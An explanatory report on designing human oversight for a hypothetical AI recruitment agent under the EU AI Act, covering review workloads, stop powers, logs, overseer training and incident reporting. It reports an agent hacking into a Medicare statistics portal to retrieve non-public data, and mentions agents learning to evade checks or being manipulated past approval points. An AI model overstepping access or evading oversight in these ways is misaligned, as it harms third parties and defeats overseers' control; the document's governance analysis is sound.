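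The list has no separate heading for checking every output before it takes effect, as recruiters do with rejections, so the software company may have to show how its confirmation step fits one of the three categories. Article 14 itself does not require this, because it does not prescribe any particular type of measure.

### Workload and conflicts

The ownership record is based on three minutes for each rejection, but four is more realistic if the recruiter has to open the CV, compare it with the criteria and note a reason. Checking all 300 proposals then takes 20 hours a day. Recruiters also have meetings and breaks, so six productive hours a day is a reasonable assumption. The employer therefore needs four reviewers (20 / 6 = 3.3).

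Berg's 15 hours cover only 225 rejections at this pace. Berg must either ask the board member to pay for 20 hours or reduce the agent's intake from 400 applications a day to 300.

Alerts would take much less reviewer time. Suppose the software flagged 32 of the 300 proposed rejections as doubtful and let the rest proceed without review. At six minutes for each difficult case, the review would take 3.2 hours a day, saving the employer almost 17 hours. One reviewer could do this, with a deputy for absences.

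The saving depends on whether the alerts include the wrong rejections. If the software picked the 32 cases at random, they would include only 1.6 of the 15 wrong rejections on average. Berg has accepted at most 3 wrong rejections a day, so the alerts would have to include at least 12 of the 15, even if the reviewer recognised every error. In that case, 37.5% of the flagged proposals would be wrong, compared with 5% of all proposals. The software company would need good test results to promise this. The other 268 applicants would also receive a rejection that no human had considered, and EU data protection law restricts such decisions. For now, the employer should pay for four reviewers and use alerts only for the invitations.

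Four reviewers have 24 productive hours between them. The four hours left after checking rejections are enough for 40 held invitations at six minutes each. If one reviewer is ill, the other three can check 270 rejections, and the last 30 should wait until the next day. Without a rule saying so, the three will probably just read faster.

The draft also has a heading on "overload and conflict". One conflict arises if the employer judges recruiters by how quickly they fill vacancies, because careful checking then counts against them. Another arises if a recruiter wants to invite an applicant whom the hiring manager wants to reject. The role description should specify who decides, and the applicant should not be rejected until that person has decided.

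All these figures will change, so someone has to repeat the calculation. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is unclear how often organisations should re-evaluate their oversight. It also notes that a checklist based on Article 14 could be extended endlessly with details such as overseers' skills and maximum working times. For the recruitment agent, the employer could recalculate whenever the software company changes the model, or when the number of applications or the average checking time rises by more than 10%.

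### The power to intervene

A recruiter who finds that the agent wrongly rejected a candidate needs to be able to overrule it without asking a manager. If overruling takes a form and a phone call while confirming takes one click, recruiters will overrule less often than they should. The screen should therefore make overruling as easy as confirming.

Stopping the whole agent is a bigger step, and the ownership record allows only Berg and Berg's deputy, Tomas Reil, to do it. Both may be away when the agent starts sending wrong messages, so every recruiter on duty should be able to pause it. Only Berg or Reil should be able to restart it. Recruiters can usually make up the few hours of work lost to an unnecessary pause, but one that comes too late can affect dozens of applicants.

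The stop function should also work without the agent's cooperation. Bristows warns that an agent may learn to avoid a check if training has rewarded it for reaching its goal by doing so. Withdrawing the agent's access to the email system is therefore more reliable than instructing the agent to stop.

### AESIA's guide and the missing Commission guidelines

Until the European standard is ready, AESIA's guide is one of the most detailed official texts on Article 14. It came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a programme in which the authorities help companies try out compliance. The guide is not binding, and its current version dates from 10 December 2025.

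AESIA distinguishes three levels of human involvement. "Human in command" means that a person bears ultimate responsibility for the system and makes the critical decisions, which should always be the case. With a "human in the loop", a person validates each action before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself and a person can reverse the action later. AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when there are many actions to check. It is wary of correcting actions afterwards because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to undo.

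Both of the guide's invented examples follow this advice. A doctor validates each dose that an insulin system proposes, and an official validates each amount that a benefits system proposes for a family. For the recruitment agent, the guide supports having a person check every rejection. It would also support having a person approve all 100 invitations, while a design that starts from risk scenarios might hold only the unusual ones for review. Approving every invitation seems excessive, because a second email can usually fix one with the wrong time.

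The guide also lets the deployer choose the level of autonomy, while the provider builds the mechanisms for it. But an employer that deploys the agent could itself become the provider if it chooses a setting that the original provider has not assessed.

To test for automation bias, AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system produces deliberately wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether overseers notice them. AESIA restricts this mode to test environments because a planted error in live operation could have real consequences. The employer could run 100 old applications through a test version with 5 planted errors and record how many each recruiter finds. The draft standard also has a heading on testing for automation bias.

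The European Commission has not filled the gap. It planned several sets of AI Act guidelines for 2026, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a repost of a Commission notice. No guidelines on meeting the high-risk requirements seem to have come out by early December. Uuk reports that a draft template appeared in November for the fundamental rights impact assessment that certain deployers of Annex III systems must carry out.

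### The objection from speed and irreversibility

Some critics doubt that Article 14(4) can work for agents, however many overseers a company employs. An agent may act before anyone checks. Bristows adds that approving every step creates a bottleneck, and that busy teams approve requests without properly checking them. It also notes that when several agents pass tasks to one another, nobody sees the steps in between. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight appears ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without humans.

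*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural problem with the example of an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If the research head approves every message, the agent saves little work, but if they look only at overall patterns, they may not see a harmful one until after the damage is done.

Part of the objection rests on too strict a reading of the law. Article 14(4) does not require a person to approve every step, and it lists "disregard, override or reverse" as alternatives. An agent that sends emails nobody can recall may still comply if an overseer can stop them before they are sent. But the overseer must be able to do this in any particular situation, and cannot if the agent sends a consequential message a second after composing it. For recruitment, the software company can build in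 a pause. It could hardly argue that a pause is technically infeasible when nothing about recruitment requires an answer within a second.

The objection is stronger when the system is used for its speed. An agent that balances an electricity grid may have to act before a person can read the alert, and pausing it could cause a blackout. People then have to control the agent mostly through what they decide beforehand.

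### Limits set in advance

One answer is to set limits on the agent before it starts, such as the cap on daily invitations. Removing a permission prevents an action altogether, but Kaptein and colleagues point out that this kind of restriction usually doesn't depend on what the agent has already done. The recruitment agent needs permission to read applications and to send email, which together let it leak an applicant's data.

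Kaptein and colleagues propose software outside the agent that checks each planned step against all the steps taken so far. The software could normally let the agent write to an applicant, but block the message if the agent has just opened another applicant's medical note. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments.

Such limits work for rules that a company can state precisely, but nobody can write a rule in advance for every way an agent might go wrong. Kaptein and colleagues themselves warn that a new restriction can push an agent onto a path nobody anticipated. Limits also cannot replace the recruiter's judgement about whether an unusual career makes someone a good candidate.

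### Approval only for irreversible steps

Oversight can also save people's attention for the steps that matter most. Bristows suggests letting routine actions run automatically with a log, sending more significant ones to a named approver, and either requiring sign-off for the most serious or irreversible ones or blocking them. The surrounding software should enforce these levels so that the agent cannot ignore them.

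Sorting steps by risk works well for an agent that takes thousands of harmless steps and a few serious ones. But rejections are both the recruitment agent's most serious output and its most common one. Sorting frees the recruiters from checking calendar entries, but it does not reduce the 20 hours of checking rejections.

It can also be hard to tell which steps are irreversible. An employer can withdraw a rejection an hour later with an apology, but after three weeks the applicant may have taken another job. Small reversible steps can also add up, as when the agent gives every early interview slot to applicants from one university.

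Even a careful approver may see the problem too late. Kaptein and colleagues point out that the violation may happen before the agent reaches the approval point, and that someone could manipulate the agent into reaching that point through a series of harmless-looking steps. They regard approval as one step in a larger system that must determine when to ask a person and what that person needs to see.

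### Anticipatory oversight

Baum and colleagues combine advance limits with later review. In what they call anticipatory oversight, the person in charge writes a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It contains rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must call a human. After the agent has worked within this agenda, the person inspects the logs and the agent's justifications and improves the agenda for the next round.

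They draw on older research into how people supervise machines. As a process becomes more automated, people can achieve less by watching it and must rely more on planning beforehand and learning afterwards. They also compare the agent with an employee to whom a manager delegates work. A new recruiter picks up the company's values from colleagues and can explain why a rule matters. The manager cannot rely on an agent to do either, so the agenda has to spell out the broader aims. Otherwise, the recruitment agent might fill Tuesday's interview slots as instructed but defeat the aim of giving every suitable applicant a fair chance.

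Baum and colleagues believe this approach is arguably in line with Article 14. It would probably not be enough on its own, because Article 14(1) requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use, and Article 14(4) requires a way to stop it. But they do not propose it as a replacement. The agenda includes the conditions for calling a human, and the human who responds needs the ordinary powers to intervene.

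Their account is philosophical, and they acknowledge its weak points. The person may write a poor agenda, the technical translation may distort it, the agent may not follow it, or the inspection may miss the failure. A detailed agenda can also create an illusion of control. A further problem for applicants is that each round of learning comes after the harm. If the monthly review shows that the agent misjudged career breaks, next month's applicants benefit, but someone still has to find and reopen the earlier rejections.

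### How much of the oversight software can do

All three answers rely on software to block actions, hold them or call a person, which Article 14(3) permits. But Article 14(1) requires that "natural persons" can oversee the system effectively, and Article 14(4) lists the abilities that the people assigned to that task are to have. A second AI model that monitors the recruitment agent can therefore be an oversight measure, but a person must still oversee the agent.

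The more cases the software filters out, the more the overseer depends on its selection. If it flags 32 rejections, the recruiter sees those 32 and has no reason to question the other 268. A monitoring model may also share the agent's weaknesses, particularly if both come from the same developer, and then it will miss the agent's errors.

An employer that wanted to rely on alerts for rejections would also have to check some unflagged cases. Suppose the 268 unflagged rejections include 3 wrong ones, the most that Berg accepts. A recruiter who checks 20 of them at random each day, which takes 80 minutes, would find about one error a week. If the software got worse and missed 6 errors a day, the recruiter would find about two a week. Chance alone could explain a difference between such small numbers, so Berg would need several weeks of samples to notice that the alerts had become less reliable.

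## Role documents, training records and proof of competence

Four recruiters now check the agent's proposals, and each can overrule a proposal or pause the agent. If something goes wrong and an authority asks how the employer knew these four people were competent, the employer will need records made before the problem arose. The AI Act requires several documents about oversight, but most come from the software company, and none has to list the overseers or what they can do.

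### Documents that the Act requires

The table follows the amended Act as Osborne Clarke reproduces it.

| Document | Who writes it | What it must contain about oversight | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Provider, before the system goes on the market | An assessment of the oversight measures the system needs; signed test reports | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
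| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | Oversight measures, accuracy, known risks, and how to interpret outputs and logs | Ten years for the provider, as part of the technical documentation; no set period for the deployer |
| Quality management documents (Article 17) | Provider | Written procedures and the accountability framework | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Certain deployers, before first use | How the deployer carries out the oversight measures | No set period |
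| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The system, automatically | Events that help people trace and monitor the system | At least six months, for whoever controls them |

Annex IV requires an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, not just a list of those it has. The software company should therefore explain why a recruiter confirms every rejection while the software holds back only unusual invitations. The people responsible for the tests must date and sign the test reports. Because no harmonised standard on oversight exists yet, the company must also set out in its quality management documents how it will meet Article 14.

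The ten-year period starts when the agent goes on the market, so for an agent launched in January 2028 it ends in January 2038, even if employers are still using it. A cautious provider would restart the period with each major version, because by 2037 the agent will have little in common with the 2028 version.

The provider must also submit the instructions for use to the EU database of high-risk systems, which is mostly public, so a rejected applicant could look up what the recruiters should have done. The employer should keep every edition it has used, because it cannot show that a recruiter followed the instructions in 2028 if it has only the 2029 edition.

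Most private employers do not need a fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city that recruits its staff with the agent would need one. It would have to describe which groups the agent could harm, how it carries out the oversight measures, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It would then send the results to the market surveillance authority. The employer in the example does not need this assessment, but it will probably need a data protection impact assessment, and Article 26(9) requires it to use the provider's information for that.

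Six months is only the minimum period for keeping logs, and it is probably too short for recruitment. The period must suit the system's purpose, and national time limits for discrimination claims range from a few months to several years. An employer that deletes its logs after six months may have no evidence to show a court in the eighth month. But data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, so the employer could reasonably base the period on the national time limit for claims and record its reasons. If the agent runs on the software company's servers, the employer may control very few of the logs, so its contract should guarantee access to them.

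### The employer's register of overseers

The Act does not require the employer to keep a register of overseers, role descriptions or training records, though keeping them is good practice. A European Commission FAQ confirms that the Act prescribes no particular internal governance.

An employer will probably still need a register. From December 2027 it must assign oversight to competent people and cooperate with the authorities that check this. If a log shows that user REC-07 confirmed a disputed rejection on 3 March 2028, the employer needs the register to find out who REC-07 was and what that person had learned by then. The employer should therefore add new entries without overwriting old ones, and keep all entries for at least as long as the logs.

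### AI literacy under Article 4

Article 4 applies to all providers and deployers, including those whose systems are not high-risk. From 2 February 2025, they had to ensure "to their best extent" that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its opportunities and dangers.

The July 2026 amendment weakened this duty. Companies must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but under a newly added sentence they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to recital 8 of the amending regulation, a strict duty did not suit every type of company and was a particular burden on smaller ones. The measures themselves remain mandatory, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), a notice from a German learning platform, points out, so companies cannot simply stop training people.

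The duty extends to other people who operate or use AI on the company's behalf, including temporary recruiters from an agency. According to *The EU AI Act's AI literacy requirement*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, the most detailed official advice is a set of questions and answers that the Commission released in May 2025. AESIA's *Article 4* reproduces answers of this kind from the EU's AI Office. At a minimum, staff should understand what AI is, which systems their organisation uses, whether it builds or only uses them, and what the risks are. Even employees who only use ChatGPT to write advertisements should learn that it can generate false information.

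A short introduction to the recruitment agent for everyone who works with it, including the hiring managers, would probably satisfy Article 4, but the four reviewers need much more training.

### The competence of overseers under Article 26(2)

Article 26(2) requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These people must actually be competent, whereas Article 4 now requires only an effort to build AI literacy. If a recruiter attends the introductory training but still cannot tell when the agent has misjudged a career break, the employer has most likely complied with Article 4 but would breach Article 26(2) by assigning that recruiter to check rejections.

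The new sentence limits only the obligation in Article 4, and the amendment left Article 26(2) unchanged. This weakens any argument by an employer that it no longer has to guarantee anyone's competence. When the European Commission proposed softening Article 4, it also said that the training obligations for deployers of high-risk systems would remain in place.

The Act lists competence and training separately, and a person can have one without the other. A recruiter with twenty years of experience may judge CVs well but not know how the agent fails, while a new graduate who has completed the course on the agent may be unable to judge an unusual career. Authority and support depend on the employer, so a course cannot replace them. For example, a competent recruiter who has 12 seconds for each case lacks the necessary support.

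How much competence is "necessary" remains open. The word ties the level to the task, so someone who only corrects the times in held invitations needs less than someone who reviews rejections. According to the answers that AESIA reproduces, relying on the instructions for use is not enough under Article 26, and the Commission's missing guidelines on the high-risk requirements will touch on literacy in connection with human oversight.

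### Clause 7.2 of EN 18286

Clause 7.2 of EN 18286, the quality management standard, covers competence. Clause 7.2 of ISO 9001, the best-known general quality management standard, covers the same subject and requires an organisation to determine what competence its people need, make sure they have it, check whether any training worked, and keep evidence. EN 18286 most likely has similar requirements.

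CEN-CENELEC explains that the standard is for organisations that provide AI systems, and it binds only those that adopt it. Its competence clause, 7.2, therefore covers the software company's own staff, such as the engineers who test the stop function and the people who write the instructions. An assessor could reasonably ask whether the designer of the confirmation screen knows about automation bias. But the software company's compliance with the clause does not show that the employer's recruiters are competent. The employer can still copy the four steps from ISO 9001, which work just as well for overseers.

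### Certificates, attendance and tests

According to the answers on AESIA's page, companies do not need certificates to comply with Article 4, and an internal record of training is enough. The European Commission also sees no obligation to use external training or certification. Both statements predate the July 2026 amendment, but they should still hold because Article 4 now requires less.

According to the same answers, Article 4 does not oblige companies to measure what their employees know. Relying on this for overseers is risky, because an employer that has never measured what its overseers can do will struggle to show that they have the necessary competence, even though Article 26(2) does not mention tests or certificates either.

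An attendance list is weak evidence of competence because the person may have understood nothing, or the course may have covered an older version of the agent. A quiz is slightly better, but a recruiter can define automation bias correctly and still approve every proposal the agent makes. The most useful test resembles the job. For example, the employer can use the "forced error" mode from AESIA's *Guía vigilancia humana* (2025) and count how many planted errors a recruiter finds.

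A test with more planted errors can separate good recruiters from weak ones more reliably. Berg accepts at most 3 missed errors out of 15, so the recruiters must catch at least 80%. Suppose the test has 5 planted errors, all equally hard to find, and the pass mark is 4. A recruiter who normally catches 80% of errors would fail 26% of the time, and one who catches only half would pass 19% of the time. With 20 such errors and a pass mark of 14, these rates fall to 9% and 6%.

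At the agent's usual error rate of 5%, the larger test would need 400 proposed rejections to include 20 errors, and checking them would take almost 27 hours at four minutes each. The employer could instead put 20 errors among 100 proposals, which would take just under seven hours to check. But errors would then be four times as common as in real work, and a recruiter who expects them may look harder, so the test is likely to somewhat overstate how well the recruiter catches errors on the job.

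The test must also count how many correct proposals a recruiter overrules. Otherwise, someone who overrules all 100 would get a perfect score.

### Evidence per action, per session or in aggregate

Training records concern what a recruiter can do. To show what recruiters actually did, the employer can log every action, log every session at the screen, or keep only totals.

For most systems, Article 12 sets only general requirements for logs. They must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose, and must cover events relevant to risks, substantial modifications and monitoring. The Act is more specific only about remote biometric identification, where the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

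AESIA's *Guía de registros*, a non-binding guide to logs, tends to favour recording individual actions. One of its examples is an AI system for promoting employees, a use close to recruitment. The log contains the time of each action, the user who performed it, the result of each evaluation, and any decision that followed with its justification. AESIA wants the log to identify users so that every action can be traced and discriminatory conduct detected early. It also advises organisations to decide what a log is for before designing it, so that they do not collect unnecessary information.

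In *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on the Commission's discussion platform Futurium, Sirkkavaara (2026) argues that agents require evidence for every consequential action. If an agent reads, exports and then deletes data, the sequence matches a typical pattern of data theft, which a monthly average would hide. Sirkkavaara promotes an open-source tool for keeping such records and so has an interest in this conclusion. Sirkkavaara also writes that deployers are most uncertain about how much detail notified bodies expect.

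Another participant, Remy Wehrung, objects that someone should first have to justify giving the agent all three permissions. Wehrung fears that supervising every step would amount to permanent suspicion, and notes that regulators do not oversee banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Sirkkavaara replies that banks do score every transaction automatically, but that people review only a small fraction.

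This reply is convincing on cost, because recording is much cheaper than reviewing. The recruitment agent proposes 300 rejections and sends up to 100 invitations a day, which makes about 100,000 records in a year of 250 working days. At 2 kilobytes each, storing them takes 200 megabytes and costs almost nothing. Reading each record for a minute would take 6.7 hours a day, which is more productive time than one recruiter has. The employer should therefore record every rejection but have people read only a sample.

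Wehrung's point about permissions still holds, because even a complete log does not show why the agent was allowed to do something. For the recruitment agent, that reason belongs in the ownership record.

Coarser records are less useful for rejections. If the employer knows only that recruiters overruled 12 of 300 proposals on a certain day, it cannot explain an individual decision to the applicant. A session record might show that a recruiter checked 45 proposals in three hours, an average of four minutes each, but the recruiter may have spent most of that time on a few difficult cases and a few seconds on each of the others.

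Session records make more sense for the invitations, because most of them go out without a human decision. The software should still log each message, but the evidence of human oversight is that a recruiter was on duty and responded to the alerts. Without a session record, the employer could not tell whether anyone was watching on a morning with no alerts.

Sirkkavaara also recommends linking the records to make later changes visible. Each record contains a short code computed from the previous one, so if someone edits an old record, the code in the next record no longer matches. This protects against undisclosed edits after a complaint, although someone who controls the entire log could recompute all the codes unless a copy exists elsewhere. Linking the records also cannot show whether a recruiter read the CV before clicking.

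### Privacy and monitoring of staff

Detailed logs contain personal data about applicants, and the AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force. A log entry for a rejection needs the application number, the agent's version, the recruiter's code, the decision and the reason, but not another copy of the CV.

The same entries show how quickly each recruiter works. The employer can use them to notice someone who confirms a rejection every 12 seconds, but could also use them to put pressure on careful recruiters. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before making them subject to a high-risk system at work. It is unclear whether this covers the recruiters, because the agent evaluates applicants, not recruiters. The Act expressly permits national law to go further. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say in the introduction of technical systems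 that can monitor employees. If the employer used an AI system to score the recruiters from these logs, that system would also fall under Annex III.

A reasonable compromise would be to record each rejection under the recruiter's code but normally give Berg only figures for the whole team. Someone outside the recruitment department could look up individual results for a stated reason, such as a complaint. The code offers limited protection in a team of four, where colleagues can easily guess who worked on a given morning. The employer should therefore also promise in writing not to use review times to set pay or targets.

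### A training record for one overseer

A useful training record contains the person's role, the system version, the training content, the practice cases, the test result, the date, the assessor and the events that require retraining. The following invented entry also includes the recruiter's powers and time, because Article 26(2) requires authority and support as well as training.

| Item | Entry |
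|---|---|
| Overseer | Ines Duarte, recruiter; code REC-07 in the logs |
| Role | Reviews proposed rejections and held invitations |
| System version | Recruitment agent 3.2; instructions for use, fifth edition |
| Authority | Can overrule any proposal and pause the agent; only Berg or Berg's deputy can restart it |
| Support | Six productive hours a day for 75 rejections and 10 held invitations |
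| Previous experience | Eight years in recruitment; none with AI agents |
| Training content | The agent's known weaknesses, automation bias, reading the agent's steps, pausing the agent |
| Practice cases | 40 old applications without names, with feedback after each; one exercise in completing unfinished bookings |
| Test result | Found 17 of 20 planted errors; overruled 6 of 80 correct proposals; paused the test agent within a minute |
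| Pass mark | At least 14 errors found; at most 8 correct proposals overruled |
| Date and assessor | 18 November 2027; Piet Hofman, internal audit |
| Open point | Missed 2 of 4 errors involving foreign qualifications; retest on these by 14 January 2028 |
| Retraining | After a new model or tool, a relevant change to the instructions, three months' absence or a poor monthly review; otherwise by 18 November 2028 |

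The assessor comes from internal audit because Berg needs four reviewers to keep the agent running and would have a reason to let a weak candidate pass. The system version matters because a new model may make different mistakes from those Duarte has learned to spot. But if the software company changed the model four times a year, repeating the full test for all four recruiters would take about 107 hours. A shorter test on the kinds of case most likely to change would be more realistic for small updates, with the full test once a year.

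Duarte passed comfortably, but a record containing only "passed" would have hidden the trouble with foreign qualifications. Until the retest, the other three recruiters should review applications that list them.

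## Escalation paths and incident reporting

If the recruiter Ines Duarte notices that the agent treats a whole group of applicants unfairly, a predefined escalation path specifies who takes over from her, how quickly they must act, and when the employer must inform people outside the company. Duarte can overrule a proposal or pause the agent, but that does not help applicants already rejected or warn the software company, whose other customers may have the same problem.

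### The parts of an escalation path

The AI Act does not prescribe a format for escalation paths. The following invented example for the recruitment agent contains the parts an employer is likely to need.

| Part | Entry for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Three similar errors about one group of applicants in a day, a message to the wrong person, or an automatic alert |
| First responder | The recruiter on duty |
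| Authority to stop | The recruiter pauses the agent without asking anyone |
| Deputy | Tomas Reil takes over if Anna Berg does not answer |
| Time limits | One hour for Berg, another hour for Reil, six hours for legal advice |
| Outside notification | Berg or Reil informs the software company and the market surveillance authority |
| Restart | Berg or Reil restarts the agent once someone has found the cause, tested the correction and recorded the result |

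The trigger for escalation should be something a recruiter can count or see. If the path only mentions "serious problems", each recruiter has to decide what is serious, and a new one may prefer to wait.

The time limits have to be short because they add up. In this path, a problem reaches a decision within eight hours even if Berg is away. If each of the three levels had one working day instead, the decision could take three days, or five if a weekend fell in between.

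Recruiters will also hesitate to pause the agent if they think this stops all hiring. Without the agent, the four reviewers would have to read all 400 applications a day. At four minutes each, this would take 26.7 hours, and the reviewers have 24 productive hours between them. The backlog would grow by about 40 applications a day, which the employer can tolerate for a week or two. This backlog figure is worth including in the escalation path.

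### Why the alert should not depend on the agent

The software company could easily instruct the agent to report its own mistakes, which may catch some of them. But an agent that wrongly treats parental leave as a lack of experience will record the rejection as correct and report nothing. A fault that makes the agent misread its instructions may also make it misread the instruction to report faults. Alerts should therefore also come from a person, or from separate software that counts messages, compares rejection rates and records every attempt to open a forbidden file.

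A case from Australia shows how long a problem can otherwise remain hidden. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

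OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

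The time limits in Article 73 of the EU AI Act did not apply to this case, because the breach happened in Australia and the limits cover high-risk systems on the EU market, and only from December 2027. For comparison, OpenAI sent its email 29 days after its internal record, almost twice the longest period Article 73 allows. The Act separately requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that another incident, involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

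Most of the delay arose because nobody noticed the breach when it happened, and a better contact address would not have changed that. But the last part of the delay is easy to avoid. The employer should agree on a named contact and telephone number with the software company, and treat a warning as delivered only when someone has confirmed receipt.

### The employer's duty to inform and suspend

Article 26(5), which the European Commission reproduces on its page about deployers, sets duties that apply at different thresholds. The deployer must always pass relevant information from its monitoring to the provider.

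If the employer has reason to think that the agent may present a risk even when recruiters follow the instructions, the employer must suspend it. The employer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority "without undue delay". Risk here means a potential to harm health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose. Both duties apply without proof that the agent discriminates.

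If the deployer (the organisation using the AI system) identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. A deployer should therefore know in advance which authority to contact and what a report must contain.

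The duty to suspend covers only risks that arise when the deployer uses the system in accordance with the instructions. If recruiters confirmed rejections without opening the CVs, contrary to the instructions, the employer could argue that it did not have to suspend the agent. This would be a poor defence, because the employer would be admitting a breach of Article 26(1). The employer should pause the agent whether or not recruiters follow the instructions.

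### The provider's corrective action

Under Article 20, if the software company has reason to think that the agent does not comply with the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the agent, depending on the problem. Withdrawal prevents further sales, while a recall removes the agent from employers that already have it. The company must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the employers that use the agent. If the agent presents a risk, the company must investigate the causes with the employer that reported the problem and inform the authorities.

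The duty to correct the agent immediately can conflict with Article 73(6). After a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. According to the European Commission, such alterations include software updates, configuration changes and modified log files. A developer who immediately rewrites a faulty instruction may therefore destroy evidence.

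The software company can prevent further harm and preserve evidence if it works in the right order. It first cuts the agent's access to email and calendars, which prevents further harm without changing how the agent judges applicants. It then saves the agent's instructions, settings and logs, tells the authority what it plans to change, and makes the correction. The underlying AI model is harder to preserve if it runs on another company's servers, because that company may replace it at any time. The software company's contract with the model maker should guarantee access to the old version for long enough to investigate.

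### Serious incidents and their time limits

An incident or malfunction is serious under Article 3(49) if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For recruitment, the relevant outcome is almost always the infringement of fundamental rights, which include protection from discrimination.

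The Act's wording does not require such an infringement to be serious or to affect many people. In its draft guidance, however, the European Commission would require a report only if the infringement significantly interferes with fundamental rights "on a large scale", and it does not define how many people that means. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. One of its examples of a reportable case is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

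A recruiter's confirmation does not normally break the causal link between the agent and the harm. The Commission's draft guidance includes indirect causes, such as an AI system's wrong analysis of a medical image that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. But it would exclude incidents that result from wrong and unexpected use or from unexpected errors by users. A software company might therefore blame the recruiters who confirmed the rejections, though this argument is weak if the company's own summaries misled them.

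The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the deadlines below, which run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. These deadlines are unchanged from before July 2026 in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces.

| Serious incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
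| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

If the provider does not yet have all the facts, it may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

A widespread infringement harms the collective interests of people in several EU countries. One form is the same unlawful practice by the same operator in at least three countries at once. If the agent rejects parents at employers in Germany, France and Spain, the two-day limit could apply. This is uncertain because the Commission's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions. A single employer cannot see what happens at other companies, so the provider has to check whether the same practice occurs across countries.

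The provider normally reports to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. The July 2026 amendment added an exception for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and these providers report to the AI Office instead. An AI laboratory that sold a recruitment agent based on its own model would report to the AI Office, while an employer using that agent would most likely still inform the national authority. The exception does not apply to the software company in the example because it uses another company's model.

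The Commission was due to publish its guidance by 2 August 2025 but published only a draft that September, along with a proposed reporting template. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the July 2026 amendment. AESIA's guide to the procedure is based on the Act as it stood in June 2024, so it does not cover the new exception.

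### The rule for financial institutions

A bank that uses a high-risk system fulfils the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. This exemption mentions only monitoring, so the bank should assume that it still has to suspend a risky system and inform the provider and the authorities.

Banks and insurers that provide high-risk systems can rely on their existing governance rules for most of the quality management system, but not for the parts on risk management, monitoring after the sale and serious incidents. If another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on them, the AI Act requires them to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The European Commission gives the example of DORA, the EU law on digital resilience in finance, under which firms report major IT incidents. If a credit-scoring model discriminated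 against minority neighbourhoods by using postcodes, the firm would have to report this under the AI Act.

The financial supervisor acts as the market surveillance authority only if the system is directly connected with financial services. Hiring staff is not a financial service, so a bank would most likely report a problem with the recruitment agent to the same authority as any other employer.

### What EN 18286 requires and what it only recommends

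Article 17 requires the software company to have written procedures for reporting serious incidents and communicating with authorities. EN 18286, the harmonised standard on quality management, sets requirements for both and for people's authority to intervene. BSI (2026) found no counterpart in ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001 to the Act's rules on incident reporting and contact with authorities, so a software company certified to both standards may still have no procedure for sending a report within two days.

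For the software company, authority to intervene should mean that an engineer on duty at night can disable the agent for all customers. If only the managing director can approve this, the company's escalation path is slower than the employer's.

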